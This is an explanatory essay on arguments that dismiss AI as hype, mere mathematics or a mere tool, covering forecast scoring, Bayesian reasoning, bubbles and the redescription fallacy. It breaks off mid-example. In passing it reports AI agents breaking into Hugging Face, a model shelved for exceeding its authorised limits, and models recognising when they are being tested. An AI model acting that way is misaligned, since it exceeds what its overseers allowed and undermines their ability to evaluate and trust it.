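# Dismissing AI as hype, mere mathematics or a mere tool: the arguments and their forecasting record

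## What counts as dismissal and how forecasts are scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that people do by thinking, such as translating a letter or reading an X-ray. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, most public argument about AI has concerned large language models (LLMs). These are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they can answer questions and write software. A developer can turn an LLM into an agent by connecting it to other programs. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to pursue a goal, with little human direction.

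The companies that build AI systems, and many people outside them, make impact claims, which are statements that AI has had or will have a large effect on the world. Other people reject these claims, often with one of a few stock replies: AI is hype, it is only mathematics, it is only a tool, it cannot do what matters, or we have heard this before. Some people who reply this way have studied the evidence and some have not, and the words alone do not show which. We need a definition of dismissal to tell these two groups apart, and a way of scoring forecasts to find out who was right.

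### Three kinds of impact claim

An impact claim may concern what AI systems can do, how they change work and the economy, or what dangers they bring. People often move from one to another within a single argument. For example, an essay by Matt Shumer, an investor who runs an AI writing company, spread widely online in February 2026. Eadicicco (2026), in *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, reported for CNN that Shumer described an AI system writing tens of thousands of lines of code for an app from a plain description and then testing the app itself. From this he argued that the technology threatened any job that involves sitting in front of a computer.

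Shumer made a capability claim about the app and an economic claim about jobs. Some experts doubted his account of the app because he was vague about which model he had used and what he had asked it to build. If they were right, his claim about jobs has less support, but someone could still establish it from employment figures. Even if the app worked as he described, employers might keep their programmers, because a programmer's job includes tasks that nobody tested and firms take time to reorganise.

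A system can be more dangerous because it works badly. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf gives the example of ShotSpotter, which uses acoustic sensors to help police locate gunfire. Early reporters assumed that it worked and worried about privacy. In 2024 *The New York Times* reported on an audit that found the system wasted New York police officers' time. By Karpf's account, police departments had spent millions on a product whose error rates never fell far enough, and officers relying on it had harassed innocent people. A critic who proved in 2012 that ShotSpotter performed badly would have refuted the claim that it worked, but strengthened the case that it was dangerous. Other dangers do depend on capability. A system would have to be very capable to outwit its makers, so evidence of slow progress is a reason to worry less about that, but not about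 forged videos.

Claims also differ in which system they are about, so two people can report honestly on "AI" while describing different products. Eadicicco cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that only 3 per cent of AI users paid for a subscription in mid-2025, and the agents that alarmed Shumer were mostly paid products.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes the direction of a claim from its speed and scale. Williams is broadly sympathetic to sceptics of the view that AI will within a few years automate its own development, surpass people at nearly every mental task and transform the world soon afterwards. But he thinks their strongest arguments show at most that the changes will be slower or smaller, not that the predicted direction is wrong. Evidence that a change won't happen by 2030 is often weak evidence that it will never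 happen.

### Reflexive dismissal and reasoned scepticism

Reflexive dismissal means rejecting a claim about AI's impact with a stock reply that the speaker would have given whatever the evidence. Reasoned scepticism means doubting such a claim on stated evidence and saying what results would change one's mind.

Suppose a software company announces that its new agent settled 60 per cent of a retailer's customer complaints over three months with no human help. One listener replies, "That's just hype. They have shares to sell, and the thing only predicts the next word. In two years nobody will remember it." Another replies, "I doubt the 60 per cent. The company counts a complaint as settled when the customer stops writing, and plenty of people stop because they've given up. If an auditor phones 200 customers whose complaints were counted as settled, and nine in ten say the agent fixed the problem,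 I'll believe the figure."

If the auditor has already called the customers and nine in ten were satisfied, the listener who asked for the audit has to concede. The listener who called the claim hype can still repeat the same objection, since the company still has shares to sell and the model still predicts words. That objection may still turn out to be correct about this agent, but it gives no reason to think the claim is true or false, because it would be the same in either case.

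Nobody can rerun history with different evidence, so the best practical check is how a person responded when the evidence changed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of LLMs, lists some of his dated warnings in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, including one from 2016 that driverless cars would keep meeting situations they could not handle. He also admits he was wrong about Winograd schemas (sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to), which machines mastered sooner than he had expected. That admission counts in his favour on this check, but the list is weaker evidence of his accuracy because he chose the entries himself.

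A critic can also hold so many doubts that no result would change the verdict. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, makes this complaint about Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry. By her account, he doubts that AI has uses, that the uses have economic value, that the revenue figures are real, that the data centres will be built, and that the market could bear it if they were. Each of these doubts might be sound, but they become a problem when a speaker who is proved wrong about one falls back on the next and keeps the verdict. The remedy is to ask both questions about each doubt separately.

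### Who the sceptics are

In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton described two camps of AI critics. People who work on AI or study it closely tend to think it is "real and dangerous", and Newton agrees with them. Critics outside the field, who post on social networks and in newsletters, tend to think it is "fake and sucks".

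According to Newton, the outsiders argued that LLMs only predict and do not understand concepts as people do, so they cannot become superintelligent (more capable than humans across the board). They also argued that making the models larger had begun to yield smaller gains and that these limits were permanent, so the industry would probably never earn back what it had spent. Newton countered with ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter-trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year, and new uses such as restoring a patient's lost voice. He accused the outsiders of "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while practitioners extended what AI could do at its best.

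Benjamin Riley, a self-described sceptic who writes about AI and education, replied within a week that Newton had misdescribed both who the sceptics are and what they believe. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, sorts them into nine groups, one of which is Marcus alone, and considers whether each of the other eight thinks that AI is fake or that it sucks. He answers no for seven of them. Cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell doubt that larger LLMs will reach human-level intelligence, but many of them expect other methods to get there. The scholars around Timnit Gebru's research institute DAIR want to resist the companies that control AI because they regard it as powerful. Teachers worry that students will let a chatbot do their thinking, which would make no sense if chatbots did not work. Riley answers "kind of" only for the group he calls neo-Luddite, in which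 he includes Zitron. When Riley pressed Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus, Newton offered Zitron and the writers of one blog.

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus objects to Newton's account of his views. He says that AI is real, that LLMs are overrated, and that they are already dangerous. He expects machines with general human-level intelligence to arrive eventually, though not soon. He thinks Newton wrongly assumed that an overrated system cannot do harm, and argues that a program that cannot recognize facts is an excellent source of propaganda. Marcus therefore responds differently to the three kinds of impact claim, doubting the forecasts of capability and profit but accepting the danger.

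Riley and Marcus have the stronger case about who believes what. Newton conceded that Marcus does not quite say that AI is fake, but complained that Marcus's arguments are useful to people who do. That complaint still holds, because a researcher may conclude from test results that "returns from scale are diminishing", and someone else may later repeat the sentence as an excuse for not looking at any results. The test for dismissal therefore applies to a particular reply and the person giving it, not to the camp that person belongs to. Riley's survey cannot show who is being dismissive, because it records what people believe and does not ask how they respond to new results. He also writes as an insider and warns that he paints with a broad brush.

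People still divide the AI debate into two sides, although the original quarrel is over. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face, Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* complained that the public was hearing only two opinions: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that such warnings are marketing. The same month, Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) described many more camps, including accelerationists who want faster development, populists on the American right who fear for jobs, campaigners against present harms such as biased hiring software, and people who see AI as a powerful but normal technology.

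### Probability, calibration and the Brier score

Claims about AI's future impact are forecasts, and meteorologists worked out long ago how to score forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that weather forecasters had argued about verification for more than half a century, largely because they could not agree on a scale for how good a forecast was. His paper dealt with probability forecasts, which give an event a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and so show how uncertain the forecaster is. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy's judgement that ignoring uncertainty generally brings the "largest possible reduction in quality and value".

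The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − oᵢ)² over N forecasts, where pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 0.8 to an event that happens and 0.3 to one that does not, the squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.09, and the score is 0.065. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. Someone who dismissed both events with a probability of 0.02 scores about 0.48, because the squared gap is about 0.96 for the event that happened and almost zero for the other.

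Because the score squares the error, forecasters do best on average by stating their honest probability. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the world, and no forecaster can remove it. The first term is zero only when p equals q. Understating the probability to look hard-headed therefore raises the expected score exactly as much as overstating it by the same amount to look visionary.

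Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 0.7, about 70 per cent of them occur. Calibration is separate from accuracy. Wilson's *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts* uses the Brier score for accuracy and the reliability diagram, a plot of stated probabilities against observed frequencies, for calibration. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days in 100. A forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster says 0.5 on 50 days, 25 of which are wet, and 0.1 on the other 50, 5 of which are wet. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better (lower) score of 0.17, because the forecasts help to distinguish wet days from dry ones.

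The figure of 30 in 100 is a base rate, which is how often claims or events of a given kind have turned out true. The past cases used to calculate it are the reference class. This class is easy to choose for rain, but most of the argument about AI is over which class to use. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) groups the fear of AI with earlier predictions that nuclear war, pollution or overpopulation would destroy civilisation. None of those has come true, so the base rate in that class is zero. But nobody would be alive to record a prediction that had come true, so survivors would see only failures whatever the risk had been. The article also acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which deserves separate evaluation. A claim that an AI system will pass a named examination by a named year belongs to a different class, whose base rate people can calculate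 from past results.

Scores of this kind need many forecasts with clear outcomes, which forecasting tournaments supply. A single estimate that AI has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity has no such record behind it. Big Technology calls these percentages guesswork and objects that using a number makes them seem mathematical. The objection is fair, but a flat "it will never happen" is no better supported and also leaves out the uncertainty.

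### False alarms, misses and automatic belief

A yes-or-no forecast can be wrong in two ways. It is a false alarm if it predicts an event that does not happen, and a miss if it says an event will not happen and it does. Forecasters can eliminate one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, a forecaster who always says no never raises a false alarm but misses every event that occurs.

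Which error is worse depends on how much harm each does. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking on average whenever the probability of the loss is greater than C divided by L. Marcus reasons similarly. He bets on diminishing returns from LLMs but still wants governments to prepare at once if there is even a 5 per cent chance that he is wrong. At 5 per cent, a fully effective precaution is worth taking if the loss would be more than twenty times its cost, so a person can consistently doubt a claim and still act on it.

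We can use the same two questions to identify automatic belief, the opposite of reflexive dismissal. A third listener hears about the retailer's agent and says that customer-service jobs are finished. When told that the auditor found only two satisfied customers in ten, the listener answers that it is early days and the next version will manage. No result would have changed this listener's mind. Karpf thinks people excuse real promises in the same way. Elon Musk has promised self-driving cars for over a decade, and Karpf expects that if his company Tesla ever delivers them, only sceptics will hold the missed dates against him. Without a binding date, a prediction like Musk's can never count as a false alarm, and for the same reason "the bubble will burst eventually" can never count as a miss.

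In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu examines the forecasts of a leading AI sceptic. He also recalls that in 2022 he reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found that both their results and their reasoning were generally wrong. His own rule is that if something is already happening, people who say it can never happen are probably wrong.

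## The argument that AI is hype

Hype is promotion that claims more than the evidence supports. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a paper on the language used to promote AI, quotes a similar definition from Placani: "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". By either definition, a critic has to compare a claim with what the system can do before calling the claim hype. Many critics instead argue that the people making the claims profit from them, that investors have paid too much for AI companies, or that even warnings about AI are a kind of advertising. These observations are often correct, but it is less clear what we can learn from them about the technology.

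### The argument from motive

AI companies gain customers and investors when people believe AI is powerful. Anyone who gains from a belief will encourage it whether or not it is true. So when an AI company says its system is powerful, we should not believe it.

In *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too*, MalwareTech applies this argument to the largest technology companies. He thinks it is rational for them to spend $100 billion each on AI research, because they can survive losing the money but might not survive a rival building human-level AI first. But they have to justify the spending to shareholders, and he regards their talk of machines that write most of the companies' code, or that might kill everyone, as "vapid bluster" meant to keep investors' support. MalwareTech admits that an outsider cannot tell how many chief executives believe what they say.

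The premises are plausible, but they support a weaker conclusion. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much weaker. Suppose we give a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true before the company says anything. The company announces the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and, because it wants the money, with probability 0.6 if it is false. These invented numbers describe a company that exaggerates more often than not when it has nothing to report.

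P(true, given the announcement) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 0.14

Of 1,000 possible claims, say 100 are true. The company announces 90 of the true claims and 540 of the 900 false ones, so 90 of its 630 announcements, or about 14 per cent, are true.

The announcement is therefore weak evidence for the claim, raising its probability from 10 per cent to 14. The announcement is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true (0.9) as if it is false (0.6), and this figure is called the likelihood ratio. A stronger motive to exaggerate brings the ratio closer to 1, and at 1 the announcement would not change the probability. The announcement would count against the claim only if the company were more likely to make it when the claim was false. For example, a company with a working product might let customers test it, so we might trust a company less if it offers only a press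 release. But the profit motive does not establish this, so a critic has to argue for it separately.

Now suppose that an independent evaluator tests the system, and confirms a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.1. Of the 630 announced claims, the evaluator confirms 72 of the 90 true ones and 54 of the 540 false ones. So 72 of the 126 confirmed claims, or about 57 per cent, are true, compared with less than 4 per cent of the unconfirmed ones. This result depends largely on the evaluator's independence. If the company pays for the test and chooses the questions, so that half of its false claims also pass, only 21 per cent of confirmed claims are true.

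When a claim comes from someone who stands to gain from it, the right response is therefore to look for better evidence. *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026), a University of Michigan policy brief, advises public bodies to ask sellers for independent evaluations and to run their own tests before they commit. Coyne also warns that many companies' claims about their current products are actually about future ones. The linguist Emily Bender calls this tactic "citations to the future" and, in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, compares it to excusing a new car that does 35 miles to the gallon because a later model will do 50. No evaluator can test a product that does not exist yet, so the second step of the calculation cannot support such a promise.

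Critics have motives too. They sell books and newsletters, and some of the sharpest criticism of AI companies comes from their competitors. If a motive were enough to refute a claim, we would have to reject the critics' claims as well.

### Exaggerations on record

AI companies have earned some suspicion, even if the figure of 0.6 for false announcements may seem harsh. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of these problems, and some have been open for decades. Nusca (2025) describes what followed in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only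 that he does not know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival company Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

The numbers in the post were real. According to Scientific American, a mathematician named Sawhney had asked ChatGPT about one problem, and it pointed him to a reference. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone to work for OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. The phrase "found solutions" was misleading because most readers would think the model had worked them out. The Decoder criticises another OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, for using the same phrase although he knew what the model had done.

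The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's staff announced a result before checking it with the person best placed to correct them. Some commentators drew a larger conclusion. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took the blunder as the latest sign that the company's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier".

That inference did not hold up well. In January 2026 Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wrote that AI had solved Erdős problem 728 "more or less autonomously". He added that the AI had needed some feedback after its first attempt, and that the literature contained similar results with similar proofs, though apparently not this result. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reported two significant solutions by language models in one month. For one of them,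 Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, had given a later OpenAI model only the problem statement. Bloom's correction still stands. Scientific American counted roughly 100 problems that AI tools had helped move to the solved list since October 2025, and literature search accounts for most of them. But a false report about one model was weak evidence of what its successors would do a few months later.

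Regulators have acted against a cruder kind of exaggeration, in which firms claim to use AI but do not. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called it "AI washing", after "greenwashing", in which companies overstate what they do for the environment. In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which agreed to pay a combined $400,000 in penalties. O'Melveny's *SEC Targets "AI Washing" in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers*, a law firm's note, describes these as the first enforcement actions of their kind. Delphia had told clients that it analysed their data with machine learning. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and, according to JD Supra's *New Settlements Demonstrate the SEC's Ongoing Efforts to Hold Companies Accountable*, had also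 misstated the assets on its platform as more than $6 billion.

These cases are a reason to doubt sellers who label their products "AI", but not AI systems themselves, since the complaint was that the firms were not using AI in the way they claimed. Fakes are also little evidence of how good real AI is, because people counterfeit what buyers value, and buyers can be wrong about what is valuable.

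### The argument from the bubble

Critics also cite share prices as evidence that AI is overrated. They say investors pay far more for AI companies than the companies' sales justify because they expect AI to transform the economy. Prices this high eventually fall, the critics argue, and when they do, that expectation will prove mistaken.

There is evidence for the premise about prices. *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), compares companies' values with their annual revenue, using figures from around 2024. Software companies were worth about 12 times their revenue, AI start-ups often about 30 times, and OpenAI about 46 times. OpenAI's ratio appears to have fallen since, because its revenue has grown even faster than its value. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, relayed a Bloomberg report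 on the company's plans, and Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cited unnamed sources for its revenue. If both reports are right, the ratio is now about 20.

According to the guide, the AI boom is financially sounder than the dot-com boom of the late 1990s because the largest AI providers already earn billions. This makes a total collapse less likely but does not rule out a crash. Investors can overpay for businesses with real customers, as British railway investors did in the 1840s.

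Investors bid up British railway shares until 1845, while promoters asked Parliament to approve thousands of miles of new line. By 1850 the shares had lost about two-thirds of their value, and companies had abandoned many of the planned routes. Over the same five years the railway network more than doubled, to about 6,000 miles, and so did the number of passenger journeys. The dot-com crash followed a similar course. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, and Amazon's shares fell by more than 90 per cent. The number of people using the internet rose every year during the crash and passed a billion around 2005.

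In 1845, it was right to say that railway shares were far too expensive, but wrong to say that railways were a fad. These examples show only that a technology can spread despite a crash, and we remember them because the technology succeeded. The market for NFTs, digital tokens that record the ownership of images and other files, crashed too, in 2022, and few people have found a use for them since. We therefore can't tell from a crash alone whether AI is a fad.

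A crash in AI shares could be evidence against the technology, depending on what caused it. If businesses cancelled their AI subscriptions because the products did not work, the crash would be real evidence. But a price war could make AI more useful while its makers' shares collapsed, because lower prices help the technology to spread and make it harder for sellers to earn back what they have spent. The Centre for Future Generations cites an OpenAI employee's statement that the price of using AI models fell by 99 per cent in 18 months. A crash that began with a rise in interest rates might have little to do with AI.

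A crash could still slow AI development, because developers need investors' money to build data centres and train larger models. Forecasts that assume ever more spending would then have to come down. AI may also benefit less from a failed boom than railways or the internet did. Railway lines and optical fibre stayed useful for decades after the companies that laid them went bankrupt, whereas AI chips go out of date within a few years. Someone who bought a data centre cheaply would soon have to buy new chips for it.

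Coyne's brief uses the idea of a bubble more carefully. She places AI near the "peak of hype" on the Gartner Hype Cycle, a consultancy's chart of how expectations of a new technology rise and fall, and warns public bodies against buying too early. This is sensible advice about timing, but it doesn't support the view that AI will come to nothing, because on Gartner's chart expectations recover after the crash and the technology settles into productive use. The chart also can't be used to identify the peak until it has passed. MalwareTech's author is certain that generative AI is in a bubble, but thinks the technology itself may still have plenty of room to grow.

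### The argument from marketing

Companies usually deny that their products are dangerous, but according to the argument from marketing, the profit motive can still explain warnings from inside the AI industry. Saying that AI could kill everyone implies that it is extremely powerful, and a reputation for power attracts investors and customers. On this view, the warning is an advertisement, and we should treat it like any other advertisement.

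Critics often call such warnings "criti-hype". The historian of technology Lee Vinsel introduced the word in 2021 with a slightly different meaning, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was objecting to critics who take a company's boasts at face value and then worry about the consequences. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of emotion AI, software that its makers say can read people's feelings from their faces. A campaigner who attacks it as a tool of mass manipulation assumes that it works. If it does not, the campaigner has helped to sell it and has overlooked the people it harms by misjudging them in job interviews.

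Vinsel's complaint is about accuracy, and critics can usefully respond by checking that a system works before warning about its power. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), the word has come to mean "hyperbolic self-criticism" that companies use to promote their technology. That complaint is about motive, which testing the system can't settle. Jones also objects, more persuasively, that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation had just set off a wave of alarm, gave little detail about how AI would wipe out humanity. When a warning comes without reasons, readers have only the speaker's authority to go on.

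Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the marketing argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. Publishers Weekly quotes the book's thesis that the AI project "has always been more fantasy than reality". In the KQED interview, Bender says that "doomers", who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and "boosters", who expect it to solve our problems, both believe that AI is imminent and inevitable, and differ only about how it ends. Philip Ball makes a similar point in Prospect in October 2026, and complains that journalists put anyone who belongs to neither group in the "sceptics box". He accepts that AI already does harm, including through disinformation and job losses, and fears that talk of extinction distracts governments from that harm.

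Bender is right that both groups assume AI systems will become very powerful, but that does not show the assumption is false. The groups also expect different outcomes, which strongly affects what they want done. One group wants to build AI faster, while some in the other want to stop building it.

The book's strongest evidence is the conduct of people who claim to fear for humanity's future. In a passage quoted by Eye magazine, it observes that they are engaged in a "mad dash towards ever-larger models". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour gives the insiders' explanation that somebody less careful will build the systems if they do not. This could be sincere, but it also conveniently turns the danger into a reason to keep going. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and announced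 his own AI company less than four months later.

The weakest premise of the hype argument is that warnings about AI help to sell it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that they do, whether or not anyone intends it, because a machine capable of ending civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". But Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, has also examined more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports are efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. The commercials promote AI for tasks such as organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter, so the companies apparently do not think that the threat of extinction sells their products. He also calls AI "deeply unpopular", which would be surprising if the warnings were successfully selling it to the public. Investors may react differently,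 since a company with the most powerful technology in history may look like a good investment. But hundreds of billions of dollars arrived after both the 2023 letter and the launch of ChatGPT, and the critics have not shown how much of that money the warnings attracted.

Even if warnings about AI do bring in money, that does not show whether AI is dangerous. Serazio accepts this when he writes that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. Seymour argues separately that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. That argument, if it succeeded, would refute the warnings whether or not they were also marketing.

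The charge also risks becoming a reply that fits any evidence. A critic can call it marketing whether a company says its system is safe or dangerous. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* is itself scornful of the industry's extinction percentages, but it describes mostly left-leaning critics responding "reflexively" to Coxon in September 2026 by saying the companies were just trying to scare people. Anyone who makes this reply should be able to describe a warning that they would not consider marketing.

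### Costly acts and disinterested warnings

One answer to the charge of hype is that warning about AI can cost the speaker money. Coxon wrote in his resignation post that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that Coxon had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told her he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

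This is true of Anthropic, but he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and could profit if alarm raises the value of the whole industry. However, his post also accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, which is unlikely to raise the value of its shares. The post drew more than 115 million views, and some people would value that attention more than money. On balance, his departure is good evidence that he means what he says, because someone who did not believe the warning would have had good reason to wait two months. The evidence is less clear for Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent and still works at Anthropic.

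A company can also lose money by withholding a model. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. An earlier case gives some reason to suspect a publicity motive. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and received a great deal of press coverage. It released the model nine months later. But OpenAI had almost nothing to sell in 2019, so the delay had little effect on its revenue. In 2026 it was competing for customers and preparing to sell shares to the public, and cancelling a release meant losing sales.

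The decision does not prove that OpenAI fears for humanity. A company might withdraw any faulty product to avoid lawsuits and angry customers, and an agent that exceeds its instructions can bring both, especially after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. But telling customers that a product does not follow instructions is a strange way to advertise it.

Most serious critics do not accuse the insiders of lying. Seymour writes that he does not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger, but he argues that they are mistaken and that their alarm serves the industry anyway. Marcus argues similarly in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down gave its makers "essentially free publicity" by proclaiming that human-level machine intelligence was close. He thinks they also helped persuade the White House that language models were vital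 to the nation's survival.

The first part of this answer is correct. A resignation can show that someone believes a claim, but it supports the claim only to the extent that the person is in a position to know. Coxon had seen the newest models up close. He told Axios that models routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which is first-hand evidence about their behaviour that other researchers can check. That experience gives him no special knowledge of how a machine might kill eight billion people, or of how likely this is to happen by 2030. If Marcus is right about publicity, campaigners have a reason to choose their words more carefully, but this has no bearing on whether the danger exists.

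Some warnings are hard to explain as advertising because they come from people who had nothing to sell. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, more than eight years before ChatGPT, and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings until his death in 2018. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and told the BBC in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Ball cites Bostrom and Hawking to show that the alarm is not new, and Hinton as a far more senior figure than Coxon or Hubinger. However, Hawking was not an expert on AI, and Bostrom was writing about machines that did not exist. Marcus, who has spent years telling people that language models are overrated, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but calls the account "disconcerting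 (and plausible)".

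## The argument that AI is only mathematics

The charge of hype is aimed at the people who sell AI. Another stock reply is about the machinery. A chatbot, it runs, is only multiplying matrices, or only doing statistics, or only predicting the next word, so it cannot really reason, understand or threaten anyone. Written out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system does only M.
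2. Nothing that does only M can do F.
3. So the system cannot do F.

Here M is a simple operation such as matrix multiplication, and F is an ability such as proving a theorem. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. But people usually state only that the system does M, which is roughly true of LLMs. They leave the listener to fill in that M can never produce F, and without that premise nothing in the argument connects M to F.

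### What a language model computes

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The model represents each token as a long list of numbers. It multiplies these lists by matrices, which are grids of numbers, so that each entry in the new list is a weighted sum of the entries in the old one. Some steps, called attention, mix in information from earlier tokens, which helps the model link a word like "it" to the right noun. After many layers of these steps, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

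The numbers in the matrices start out random. During training, the model receives a passage such as "The cat is on the" and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next, perhaps "mat", and changes the numbers in the matrices slightly to make that token more probable. After billions of these steps, the model predicts text well. Developers then usually train it further. In one common method, people rank several answers to the same question. Developers train a second program to predict these rankings, then adjust the model towards answers that the program scores highly.

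The phrase "only matrix multiplication" is slightly inaccurate. Multiplying by one matrix and then by another gives the same result as multiplying once by a third matrix, so a hundred layers of pure multiplication could do no more than one layer. Designers therefore put a simple non-linear step between the multiplications, such as replacing every negative number with zero. A critic can accept this correction and still say that the model does only multiplication and a few other simple steps.

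### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner coined the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system lacks an ability because we can describe its workings in simpler terms. A piano is a set of hammers striking strings, but it would be odd to conclude that pianos cannot produce harmony. Millière and Buckner say the argument about AI is valid only if the critic adds evidence that a system of this kind is inherently incapable of the ability in question.

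Critics sometimes reach the missing premise through the fallacy of composition, the assumption that a whole must lack whatever its parts lack. They argue that because no single multiplication understands English, a trillion of them cannot either. *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book that warns of human extinction from AI, replies that a computer can store a photograph of flowers as 1s and 0s without the picture being about numbers. Some inferences from parts to whole are sound, since a bridge whose every part is steel is itself steel. But abilities often depend on how the parts fit together, and a description of one part leaves that out.

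We can also test an argument by applying the same reasoning to a case where we already know the answer. The equivalent argument about brains is that a brain only passes electrical and chemical signals between cells, and nothing that only passes such signals can prove a theorem, so no brain can prove a theorem. Mathematicians use their brains to prove theorems, so the premise about signals must be false, although it sounds at least as plausible as the one about matrices. Philosophers say that an argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish something false.

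The comparison with brains does not show that LLMs can do F. A pocket calculator also does only arithmetic, and it cannot write a novel. A critic may also reply that brains have something computers lack, such as a body. That could be a good argument, but it rests on the importance of bodies, and the critic can make it without mentioning mathematics.

The slogan remains persuasive partly because it has two meanings. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other* compares "AI is just linear algebra" with a review that dismisses Tolstoy's novel as ink on paper. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such a sentence a "deepity", meaning that it is true but trivial on one reading and would be important on the other if it were true. Listeners accept the trivial reading and then believe the important one as well.

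An OpenAI model solved an Erdős problem for Liam Price. Anyone who had said that no next-token predictor could solve an open problem in mathematics must either withdraw the claim, since one counterexample refutes it, or accept that the model does more than predict tokens.

### A limit that someone proved

A sound version of the argument has to define M precisely enough to prove things about it, define F as a task that a system clearly passes or fails, and show that the system in question is confined to M. A famous argument about the simplest kind of artificial neuron meets all three conditions.

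A threshold unit takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The task is XOR, or "exclusive or", which means outputting 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. To do this the unit would have to satisfy four conditions:

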